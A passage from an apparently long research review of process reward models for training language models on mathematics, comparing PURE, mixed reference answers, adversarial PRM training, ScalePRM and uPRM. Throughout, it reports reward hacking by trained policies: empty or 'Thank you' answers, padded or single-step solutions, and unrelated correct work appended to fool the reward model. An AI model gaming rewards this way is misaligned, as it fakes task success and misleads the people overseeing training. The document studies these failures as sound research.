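For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the combination reached 73.2% on MATH500, compared with 72.0% for reference answers. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could be chance. The fall from 61.4% to 58.0% with the PRM alone could also be chance. The same run's fall on GSM8K is harder to explain by chance, but its score on Minerva Math improved.

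The comparison with reference answers has other problems. The 7-billion-parameter runs lasted only 73 steps, which is too short to show whether the combination stays stable over long training. Solutions could be up to 3,072 tokens long in the run with reference answers, but only 1,024 in the runs with the PRM. The 3-billion-parameter model also started out well ahead of the larger one on GSM8K, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on formatting. Some of the combination's gain may therefore come from better formatting.

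The PRM had also seen the prompts in the 3-billion-parameter run before. Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, using the reference answers to make the labels. Ghimire and colleagues trained the smaller policy on the same problems. They did not use the answers in the policy's reward, but the PRM had already been trained on labels made from them. The larger policy is the better test of generalisation because it was trained on DAPO-17k, a separate collection of difficult problems, although some of these may also be in MATH.

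### Scoring a solution by its worst step

One remedy changes how training shares out the step scores. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, step $t$ receives

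$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

Suppose a PRM gives positive scores to good steps and negative scores to bad ones, and scores the five steps of a wrong solution 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. Summing the scores from each step onward gives the steps 1.4, 0.6, −0.2, −1.0 and −0.4. Training would make the opening more likely even though it led to a wrong solution, and adding harmless steps to the opening would raise the reward further. With the minimum, only the worst step's score counts, so the first four steps each receive −0.6 and the last, which comes after the worst step, receives 0. Extra steps therefore cannot raise the reward.

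Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it for reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, as the policy learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it. When they used the minimum step reward instead, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached the same accuracy as training on reference answers in about 30% of the training steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks.

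| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | All reference answers, no PRM | PRM plus answers to 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

These are strong results for training on PRM scores alone, and much better than those of Tiwari and colleagues. But the conditions were much easier, because the policies could already solve many of the problems and the PRM had learned from problems in the same collection. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, and finding it requires reference answers.

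The choice of checkpoint matters because the minimum only delays reward hacking. In the PRM-only run, accuracy dropped sharply at step 270 while the PRM score rose. Responses shrank to phrases such as "Thank you" or to nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a polite phrase a high score even when the solution is missing. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone. They expect that a PRM that writes out its judgement could avoid this failure, and GenPRM's completeness score is one way to do so. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also reports that hacking occurred with a PRM trained on human labels, and substantially later with one trained without labels.

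### A few reference answers

The last column of the table shows a second remedy. Cheng and colleagues gave the trainer reference answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems and added a verifiable reward for those. The PRM supplied the only reward for the rest. Training remained stable, and average accuracy was higher than with the PRM alone or with only verifiable rewards on all 8,000 problems.

The mixed reward's 53.3% average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B looks better than it is, because much of its lead comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. On AMC23, the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the average is 46.0% with the mixed reward, 45.4% with the PRM alone and 45.3% with all the reference answers. For the other two models, the mixed reward still leads the PRM alone by about 2.5 points without AMC23.

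Even fewer answers may be enough to prevent a collapse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes experiments with a language model as the judge instead of a PRM. Without reference answers, rewards rose while accuracy fell late in long training runs. When the judge was given the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

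The right balance depends on the strength of the rewards. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's share of the mixed reward, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. Both the answer checker and the PRM accepted these solutions, and within five updates they dominated the policy's output.

A more serious limitation for prompts that truly lack labels is that Cheng and colleagues chose the 800 problems with answers at random from the same collection as the rest. A trainer with open problems or a new subject would have answers only to different, probably easier, problems. A policy might then learn to solve those and still exploit the PRM on the others, since nothing in the reward prevents it from treating the two groups differently.

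### Training the PRM on generated mistakes

Trainers can also try to correct a PRM's weaknesses before training a model against it. In Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a generator rewrites correct steps to make them wrong, and the PRM learns to detect the errors. The generator receives +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for one that it rejects and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives +1 for each right judgement and −1 for each wrong one. As each model improves, the other's task becomes harder. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, and later took a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one. Half of the PRM's training examples were correct steps, and the rest came from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The earlier versions were included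 so that the PRM would not forget how to detect old mistakes.

Juneja and colleagues then trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on MATH with GRPO, using the PRM as the reward. JEEBench is a set of problems from an Indian university entrance exam.

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Reference answers | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
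| PRM trained on search data | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

The adversarially trained PRM did best on all three benchmarks, and its lead over reference answers was largest on JEEBench, which differs from the training problems. However, these post-training accuracies don't show whether the PRM's score and the policy's accuracy would have diverged in a longer run, as they did for Cheng and colleagues.

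The method also needs labelled problems. The generator starts from the worked solutions in MATH. An algorithm then checks whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and operations with those in the reference solution. A trainer could apply the finished PRM to unlabelled prompts but could not use those prompts to generate new mistakes in the same way.

This method protects only against the kinds of mistake that the generator produces. The PRM still accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms did not alternate in sign. Juneja and colleagues suspect the generator, an 8-billion-parameter model, was too weak to produce such errors. The generator also changes one step at a time, so its examples would not include solutions to a different problem or the empty answers that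 Cheng and colleagues saw.

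## Labels from repeated model checks: ScalePRM

The PRMs in the most successful of these training runs had learned from human marks, reference answers or worked solutions. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried to do without all three in *SPARK*, and renamed the method ScalePRM when they later revised the paper. They get step labels by having a language model check each solution many times and taking a majority vote.

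### A million checks

The method has five stages:

1. Take 8,000 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and set their answers aside.
2. Have a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, write eight solutions to each, or 64,000 in all.
3. Have a 32-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen3 series, the checker, assess every solution 16 separate times. Each check explains and marks every step, then says whether the final answer is correct.
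4. Take a majority vote on each step, and keep one check, chosen at random, whose marks match the majority on every step.
5. Train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write checks like the ones kept.

That is about a million checks, and after filtering they yield some 63,000 training examples. The result is a generative PRM, which writes its marks as text. One version, here called the plain PRM, writes only the marks and a final verdict. The other, PRM-CoT, explains each mark before giving it. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for written reasoning.)

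The checker's instructions include an example about compound interest. A student writes $1.0175^{20}$ as 1.419067, when it is 1.41478, and so gets \$42,354 instead of \$42,409. The example's check marks that step and the next two wrong, even though the last one only rounds the result, so steps that inherit an error count as errors.

This convention affects how the votes add up. Suppose that seven of the 16 checks put the first error at step 3, five put it at step 5, and four find no error. A vote on the verdicts rejects the solution by 12 to 4. If the trainer then picks one of those 12 checks at random, the label puts the error at step 3 with probability 7/12 and at step 5 otherwise. In a vote on the steps, step 3 has seven votes against it and step 5 has 12, because the checks that put the error at step 3 also count against step 5. The label therefore always puts the error at step 5, which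 is the median position. Voting on the steps removes the randomness of picking one check, but the median can still be the wrong step.

Critique and revision is an alternative that takes less compute. The checker assesses the solution once, criticises its own assessment, and uses both to produce a corrected assessment. The table shows how PRMs trained on each kind of label performed on ProcessBench.

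| How the checker made the labels | Plain PRM, F1 | PRM-CoT, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Critique and revision | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on verdicts | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on verdicts, then critique and revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on steps | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the reference answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |

For the plain PRM, critique and revision gave about half the gain of the step vote, with three model calls per solution instead of 16. Adding critique and revision after a vote on verdicts helped one PRM slightly and hurt the other. Without this training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2 as a judge, so training on labels from even a single check improved it a good deal.

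The step vote also beat labels from a checker that could see the reference answers. A reference answer shows whether a solution's final answer is correct, but not which step went wrong. The checker may accept a flawed derivation because its final answer matches, or mark a sound step as wrong because the final answer doesn't. Flawed derivations can still reach correct answers, and the ProcessBench experts found a wrong step in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that did.

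But the answers still helped, raising the plain PRM's F1 score from 63.9 to 66.4. The paper describes no voting in that run, so the comparison is between 16 checks without the answer and, apparently, one check with it. Sixteen checks with the answer might have done better than either. The plain PRM's lead of 1.1 points is also small for a test of this size, although it led on all four parts of ProcessBench.

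### Errors that voting cannot remove

Voting works very well when the checks make mistakes independently. If each check judges a step correctly 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, a majority of five 90%, and a majority of 16 about 98%. But ScalePRM's 16 checks come from the same model, so they are likely to share some mistakes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of error involved. They analyse votes on final answers, but their result for two possible answers also fits a step that is either correct or incorrect. Let $\rho$ be the chance that one check judges a particular step correctly, and $m$ the number of checks. If $\rho$ is above one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most

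$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2},$$

which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. If $\rho$ is below one half, the same expression limits the chance that the majority is right. More checks then make the wrong label more certain.

Voting therefore helps much less if some steps reliably mislead the checker. Suppose that each check is right 80% of the time on 90% of steps, and 30% of the time on the other 10%. The average for one check is still 75%, but a vote of 16 is right on only about 90% of steps instead of 98%, and so is a vote of 1,000. The size of the majority doesn't reveal the misleading steps, because the checker can be consistently wrong on them.

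Training a PRM on tens of thousands of examples can itself average out many random label mistakes, but not a mistake that appears in the labels every time. *TRUER* (2026) makes this criticism of related methods that train a verifier on a model's consensus. It instead trains a corrector on labelled problems from another source, emphasising cases where the majority was wrong.

Using different models as checkers would help only if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The number of independent votes to which $k$ judges are equivalent is roughly

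$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. These sentences are often ambiguous, even to people, so the figures need not carry over to algebra.

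*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports similar results in mathematics, using eight model judges' verdicts on solutions to MATH500 problems. A third of the wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised acceptance of correct solutions from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The gap between the two rates, which drives learning in GRPO, stayed at 42 points. But on the science questions in GPQA, voting reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Whether voting helps depends on how many of the wrong solutions most judges accept.

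A trainer could instead reject a solution if any check finds a flaw. If each check independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, a majority of 16 will catch it only 3% of the time, but at least one will catch it 99.7% of the time. However, this rule also rejects more correct solutions. If a single check wrongly rejects 5% of them, the rule will reject 56% with 16 independent checks.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting barely improved the checking of olympiad proofs, while rejecting a proof if any check reported a flaw brought steady gains. They also reviewed 20 proofs that graders had passed and GPT-5 had rejected under a version of this rule. Nine had serious errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were nonsense. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, which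 is from the same series as ScalePRM's checker and close to it in size, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The stricter rule therefore suits strong checkers, and might have added many false alarms to ScalePRM's training data.

### Training on the PRM's verdicts

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues used the PRMs trained on step votes as the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first trained it to write solutions in a fixed format, using a larger model's solutions to 113,000 problems. Then they ran GRPO on 17,000 new problems, with 16 solutions to each. In the main runs, the reward was 1 if the PRM's final verdict was "yes" and the format was valid, and 0 otherwise. The step marks affected the reward only by influencing the verdict.

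The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, first with a single answer per problem and then over 16 sampled answers. The second average is calculated from the paper's results for each benchmark.

| Reward | PRM's F1 on ProcessBench | One answer | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Reference answers | – | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Plain PRM | 67.5 | 44.1% | 40.3% |
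| PRM-CoT | 65.7 | 47.4% | 45.2% |

PRM-CoT's lead over reference answers is better supported than many of the differences in the previous section. When measured with one answer per problem, the lead comes partly from solving one more problem on each of two 30-problem AIME tests. But it was no smaller when measured over 16 samples, and PRM-CoT came first on all six benchmarks by both measures. The plain PRM was about level with reference answers by one measure and slightly behind by the other. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues also tried random rewards as a control, and accuracy stayed flat.

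The PRM with the lower F1 score on ProcessBench worked better as a reward for reinforcement learning. ProcessBench tests whether a PRM can find the first error in solutions that other models wrote before the test. In reinforcement learning, the PRM only has to judge whether a solution is right, but the policy writing the solutions keeps changing in response to the reward. Explaining each step before marking it may make a PRM less likely to accept wrong solutions as the policy's responses shift. The experiment can't confirm this, but as with best-of-n, the ranking on ProcessBench didn't predict which PRM would be more useful.

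A reward based on reference answers also gives full marks to bad reasoning that ends in the right answer, which PRM-CoT can avoid. If this explains the result, a PRM trained on imperfect labels can beat a reward based on reference answers because the PRM measures something closer to what the trainer wants.

### The majority vote as the reward

Instead of using votes to label data for a PRM, a trainer might skip the PRM and reward the policy for agreeing with the vote. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) did this with final answers. The policy writes several solutions to a problem that has no reference answer. The most frequent answer becomes the label, and every solution that ends in it earns a reward of 1. The paper reported that the trained policy could become more accurate than the original policy's majority vote, and that the results came close to those from training on the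 real answers.

Part of the explanation is an effect that the TTRL paper calls a "lucky hit". Suppose that one of 16 solutions is correct, three share the same wrong answer, and the other twelve each have a different wrong answer. The vote picks the shared wrong answer, but the twelve other wrong solutions still correctly receive 0, so 75% of the rewards are accurate.

On this problem, though, the policy still learns a wrong answer. The correct solution receives no reward and three of the 15 wrong ones are rewarded, so the pass rates are $a=0$ and $b=0.2$. By Rad and colleagues' formula, accuracy falls whenever $a$ is below $b$. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the rewarded answer becomes more frequent, wins the next vote by a larger margin, and becomes harder to displace. The share of problems with a false majority also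 rises sharply with difficulty.

According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), voting can keep helping only if the majority answer is more accurate than a typical single solution in every round of training. When Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues rewarded a policy for agreeing with the majority of 16 solutions, it at first improved about as fast as with reference answers. After 150 steps it collapsed, having learned to give the same wrong answer every time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that rewards drawn from a policy's own outputs all eventually led to collapse, whatever the training settings, because they amplify preferences the policy already has. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about when such rewards can replace reference answers.

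ScalePRM avoids this loop because a different model produces the votes before the policy's training begins. The policy therefore can't change the votes by making its own answers more consistent, but it can still learn to produce solutions that the finished PRM overrates.

### Three exploits

The policy found one such weakness within 50 to 100 steps when the reward had no format rules. One problem asks how many minutes a 9-kilometre walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The policy correctly worked out the walking speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, but gave this intermediate result as its answer. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, which was unrelated to the problem. The reward model gave the response full marks, although the correct answer is 204. Rewards rose to 1.0 while accuracy fell almost to zero.

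This resembles the extra questions that policies added under the self-certainty reward. An ORM trained on the same data also collapsed, but not until about step 400. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues stopped the exploit by rewarding only responses that had exactly one answer section, one boxed result and nothing after the answer.

The other two exploits appeared when they put the step marks into the reward directly. One formula was

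$$r=0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are marked correct and $y$ is the verdict. A solution with one step marked wrong out of five earns 0.32 from the first term, and one with a single such step out of twenty earns 0.38. The policy learned to pad. After 80 training steps it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, and after 270 it took 39 to solve the same problem, with separate steps for remarks such as that $17_b$ is a number in base $b$.

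Another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, had the opposite effect. The policy began to put its whole solution inside a single step. In a group where most solutions have ten steps, each correct step in those solutions is worth 0.1, but the only step of a one-step solution is worth 1 if it is correct.

A third way of using the marks, selective advantage, gave the best results. It trains on a step only if the step's mark matches the solution's outcome, so that a correct step in a failed solution isn't punished. It averaged 44.0% on MATH500 and two AIME tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. But it also led to padding, because PRM-CoT finds few errors in very long solutions. The padding stopped when the trainers added a penalty tied to the steps, and the one-step exploit likewise occurred only without such a penalty.

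A program can enforce all these rules on any prompt, with or without labels. The rules work because the exploits changed the format of the solution. A format rule can't stop a policy from learning a plausible but false argument that the checker's vote also accepted. The trainers could also detect the exploits from benchmark accuracy, which can't be measured on unlabelled prompts.

### When weak supervision is enough

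The choice of policy may also have helped. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with very few problems, with wrong labels, or with no labels. Each wrong label was the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so the errors resembled those of a false majority. Up to 30% wrong labels did little harm in most cases. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, but Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse with 50% or more.

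Using majority voting as the reward helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training. A general-purpose Qwen model improved for a while on science problems but collapsed after 500 steps. ScalePRM's policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had extra mathematical training, so its success doesn't show that a model without such training would learn from the same PRM.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues trace the difference to faithfulness, meaning whether a solution's reasoning supports its final answer. With eight training problems, Llama reached its maximum reward in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH500. The specialised Qwen model, half the size, took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama often gave correct answers after reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests it was memorising. Training a Llama model on worked reasoning first enabled it to learn from weak rewards, and the results were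 better still when this followed training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

This preparation used reference answers, because the researchers kept only worked reasoning that ended correctly. They had also selected the training problems by testing each model 16 times on each problem and discarding any that it always or never solved. Even the majority-vote runs therefore used prompts screened with an answer key. On unlabelled prompts, a trainer couldn't remove the problems that the policy never solves, on which the vote is sure to be wrong.

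### How much ground truth remains

ScalePRM is "reference-free" in a similarly limited sense. Its PRM training used no answers to the 8,000 problems, but the answers existed. The problems came from a collection built for training with verifiable rewards, so they are clearly stated and have short answers that a program can check, while open problems may have neither property.

Some of what the PRM learned may also have come indirectly from labelled data, through the checker. In the main experiments, the checker has more than twice as many parameters as the PRM and comes from a later generation of models. Its developers may well have trained it on mathematics problems with known answers, as is now common. This hardly matters to a trainer who wants a good PRM cheaply, but it does matter if the hope is to extend a model's judgement beyond what people have already labelled, because voting only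 recovers judgements that the checker makes correctly more often than not.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues write that extending the method to new domains would require only more computation. However, they tested it only on mathematics, and the closest evidence from other subjects is discouraging. When Zeng and colleagues removed the reference answers and marking criteria from VersaPRM's labeller, it passed only two of the 30 solutions it had passed before. That labeller was an older model and checked each solution only once, but repeating the check 16 times would not help if a model rejects most correct solutions in a subject, because it would reject them more consistently.

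## Training without any labels: uPRM

ScalePRM takes its labels from a checker that is larger and newer than the PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, by Artyom Gadetsky, Maxim Kodryan and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland, does not use a stronger checker. Their method, uPRM, starts from one general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and uses that model's own judgements to train a PRM. It trains on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels.

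### Scoring a position for the first error

The label for a solution is the position of its first wrong step, or "no error". To test a candidate position, the method inserts a "+" after every earlier step and a "−" after the candidate step, and cuts the solution off there. The language model reads this text, and at each mark it assigns one probability to "+" and another to "−", which the method rescales to add up to 1. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are these probabilities after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

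$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

For "no error", the first term drops out and the sum runs over all steps. This is the usual PRM training objective with the language model's probabilities in place of the PRM's.

Suppose that a solution has three steps and the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7.

| First error | Marks | Calculation | $e^{S}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.1 | 0.100 |
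| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.360 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.162 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.378 |

The four numbers add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the possible labels. "No error" is the most probable label, by a small margin. If the model had given the third step 0.66 instead of 0.7, the most probable label would have been an error at step 2.

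### Why solutions are scored together

Language models tend to judge more reliably when given several cases at once. uPRM therefore joins about 13 marked solutions into one long text and averages their scores. The marks on each solution serve as examples for later ones. If the candidate labels put a "+" after 7 × 8 = 54, the text contains an example of wrong arithmetic marked as correct, and the model predicts the marks that follow with less confidence. Labels that all follow one rule familiar to the model are easier to predict, so they score higher.

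The easiest rule to follow is to give every solution the same label. After ten solutions marked entirely "+", the model assigns a high probability to another "+" whatever the next step contains. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution was labelled "no error" or when every solution was labelled as having its first error at step 1. They added a penalty that applies only when these two labels together cover more than about 75% of the batch. In a batch of twelve solutions of equal length, nine can have these labels without penalty.

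Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with a related method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They search for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. They rule out uniform labels by logic, since two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. That constraint holds for any policy, whereas the uPRM penalty assumes that a fair share of solutions go wrong somewhere after the first step. The true labels might break the 75% limit when a strong policy solves easy problems. Changing the limit made no significant difference on PRM800K, but a trainer with unlabelled prompts would not know how many solutions were flawless.

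### From the joint score to a PRM

The PRM is the same language model with a small set of added weights and a new output layer, which gives a probability of correctness after each step. Training repeats a short cycle. The PRM reads each solution separately and draws a position for the first error from its own probabilities. The original model scores the whole batch of drawn positions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring positions more likely. The full objective is

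$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)\big]+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n),$$

where $p_n$ is the PRM's distribution over positions in solution $n$ and $H$ is its entropy, which is large when the PRM is undecided. After training, the PRM scores solutions one at a time like any other.

If the model scored each solution alone, the best distribution would be proportional to $e^{S/\gamma}$. With $\gamma=1$, that is the last column of the table above, and training would only copy the judgements the model started with. With joint scoring and $\gamma=1$, however, the PRM's entropy fell almost to zero by training step 400, probably because confident labels on some solutions make the labels on the others more predictable, which rewards further confidence. With $\gamma=9$, the PRM stayed close to uniform and learned little. The researchers chose $\gamma=3$ by watching the entropy curves, which requires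 no labels. They couldn't have used the joint score to choose, because it was highest in the $\gamma=1$ run.

Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for supervised training on the same solutions.

### Finding errors

The first two rows of the table compare uPRM's F1 scores on ProcessBench with those of the untrained model, which scored each solution alone and took the most probable position. The other two rows give scores from Zheng and colleagues for the same 14-billion-parameter model when it writes out an assessment before answering, and for a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

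| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, marks only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Untrained model, written assessment | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 |
| PRM trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

uPRM gains 8 to 13 points over its starting point, and the gains are larger on the two hardest collections. Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for the whole improvement, but the comparison changes two things at once, since the baseline has had no training at all. A PRM trained on the scores of single solutions would separate them, although the calculation above suggests that it would gain little.

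The baseline is also weak, because the model has to answer with a single mark and can't work anything out first. When it can, it does slightly better than uPRM on three of the four collections and about equally well on Omni-MATH. uPRM therefore recovers most of what the model could already do by reasoning in writing, with much less computation per solution. A PRM trained on human labels still does much better than uPRM at half the size, although it started from a model specialised in mathematics. ScalePRM's plain PRM, which started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as uPRM, averaged 67.5, compared with 48.4 for uPRM.

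In absolute terms, uPRM makes a lot of mistakes. On Omni-MATH, it finds the first error in 34% of flawed solutions and marks 48% of correct ones as correct. Even on the PRM800K solutions it trained on, the figures are only 33% and 65%.

### Choosing between solutions

To compare reranking, the researchers trained sPRM, a supervised counterpart with the same starting model and design as uPRM, on the human labels for the same solutions. They then tested how well ten PRMs, including these two, chose the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, uPRM scored 60.1% and sPRM 60.0%, and the other eight scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

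This test hardly separates the PRMs, although the paper presents the result as evidence that uPRM is competitive with supervised ones. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, which averages 28.4 on ProcessBench, scored 60.0%, and the PRM trained on human labels in the table above, which averages 56.5, scored 60.4%. Repeated runs with the same PRM varied by more than this 0.4-point difference on single benchmarks. No PRM clearly outscored the others, although a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%.

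Tests with weaker policies are more informative. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy, accuracy averaged over the same benchmarks rose from 14.6% with one solution to 31.7% with 256 candidates and uPRM. A tree search in which the PRM also chooses which partial solutions to continue gave the best results, beating majority voting by 6.9 points for this policy and by 4.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary best-of-n with uPRM beat majority voting by about 4 and 3 points, respectively. For larger policies, majority voting was harder to beat, and the tree search made results worse.

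### Reinforcement learning against a supervised twin

The most striking results come from reinforcement learning. The researchers used the method of Cheng and colleagues, in which only the worst step counts, on the harder MATH problems (levels 3 to 5). They ran each combination of policy and reward three times, for 532 training steps. The table shows average accuracy on the same three benchmarks, calculated from the paper's separate results. An asterisk means that at least one run began reward hacking and the figure comes from the last checkpoint saved before then.

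| Policy | Reference answers | sPRM | sPRM plus 10% answers | uPRM | uPRM plus 10% answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | Collapsed | 47.2%* | 48.6%* | 48.2%* |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | Collapsed | Collapsed | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 45.8%* | 46.5%* | 47.3% | 47.2% |

With sPRM as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 steps, before the first checkpoint, so there was no checkpoint to test. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred steps. With uPRM, both Qwen2.5-Math policies finished training without any sign of reward hacking, even when no problem had a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed with both rewards, at around step 100 with uPRM and around step 30 with sPRM.

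sPRM may not be typical of PRMs trained on human labels. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on PRM800K too, and it lasted until step 270 when it was the only reward, though with half the learning rate. At the full learning rate, with answers to 10% of the problems, their training stayed stable, while every policy trained in nearly the same way with sPRM eventually collapsed. The experiment is good evidence that uPRM is sturdier than its twin, and much weaker evidence that PRMs without labels are sturdier in general.

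uPRM's lead over reference answers also varies with the baseline. The largest, 4.1 points, is for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same policy on reference answers, it averaged 46.0% on these benchmarks, against 43.2% here. They reported their best checkpoint, which accounts for some of the difference, but against their figure uPRM's lead would be 1.3 points.

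All three policies are Qwen2.5 models. Gorbett and Shirazi cite earlier findings that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong, whereas Llama and OLMo models don't. Random rewards did not improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the ScalePRM experiments, where the policy had first learned a fixed format, so the effect depends on the set-up. A run with random rewards, or with a Llama policy, would show how much of the gain here comes from uPRM's scoring.

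### Two ways of collapsing

After collapsing under sPRM, the policy wrote nothing or just a few line breaks, and received a reward of about 0.65. Under uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and uPRM scored this 0.99.

That score is accurate, since the step is correct. The problem is using step scores as the whole reward, because a solution that stops early has fewer steps that could lower the minimum. The paper calls this form of hacking milder, and the output does read better, but neither policy answers the question. A rule that gives no reward without a final answer would catch both.

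Gadetsky and colleagues considered two explanations for uPRM's greater resistance to empty answers. The human labels might contain a pattern that a PRM learns too literally, or the resistance might come from training by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They had uPRM label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a third PRM on those labels with ordinary supervised learning. When Qwen2.5-7B trained against this PRM, the empty answers disappeared. The policy still exploited the reward by putting an entire solution into a single step, though the solution in the paper's example is complete and correct.

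This suggests that the labels are responsible, at least for the one policy tested, but it is unclear which property of the labels matters. Greater accuracy is an unlikely explanation because uPRM often disagrees with the human marks on those solutions.

### Stopping in time

The figures with asterisks assume that someone can tell when hacking began. In these runs, a trainer could have told without reference answers, because at each collapse the reward jumped, the responses became much shorter and the policy moved sharply away from its starting point. A trainer can measure all three on any prompt. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the trainer would go back to the last one before the jump.

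But the last checkpoint before a visible collapse isn't necessarily the best, because accuracy may have peaked earlier, and finding that peak requires known correct answers. A policy that drifted towards full-length, plausible but wrong solutions might also show no jump.

### Accuracy and teaching

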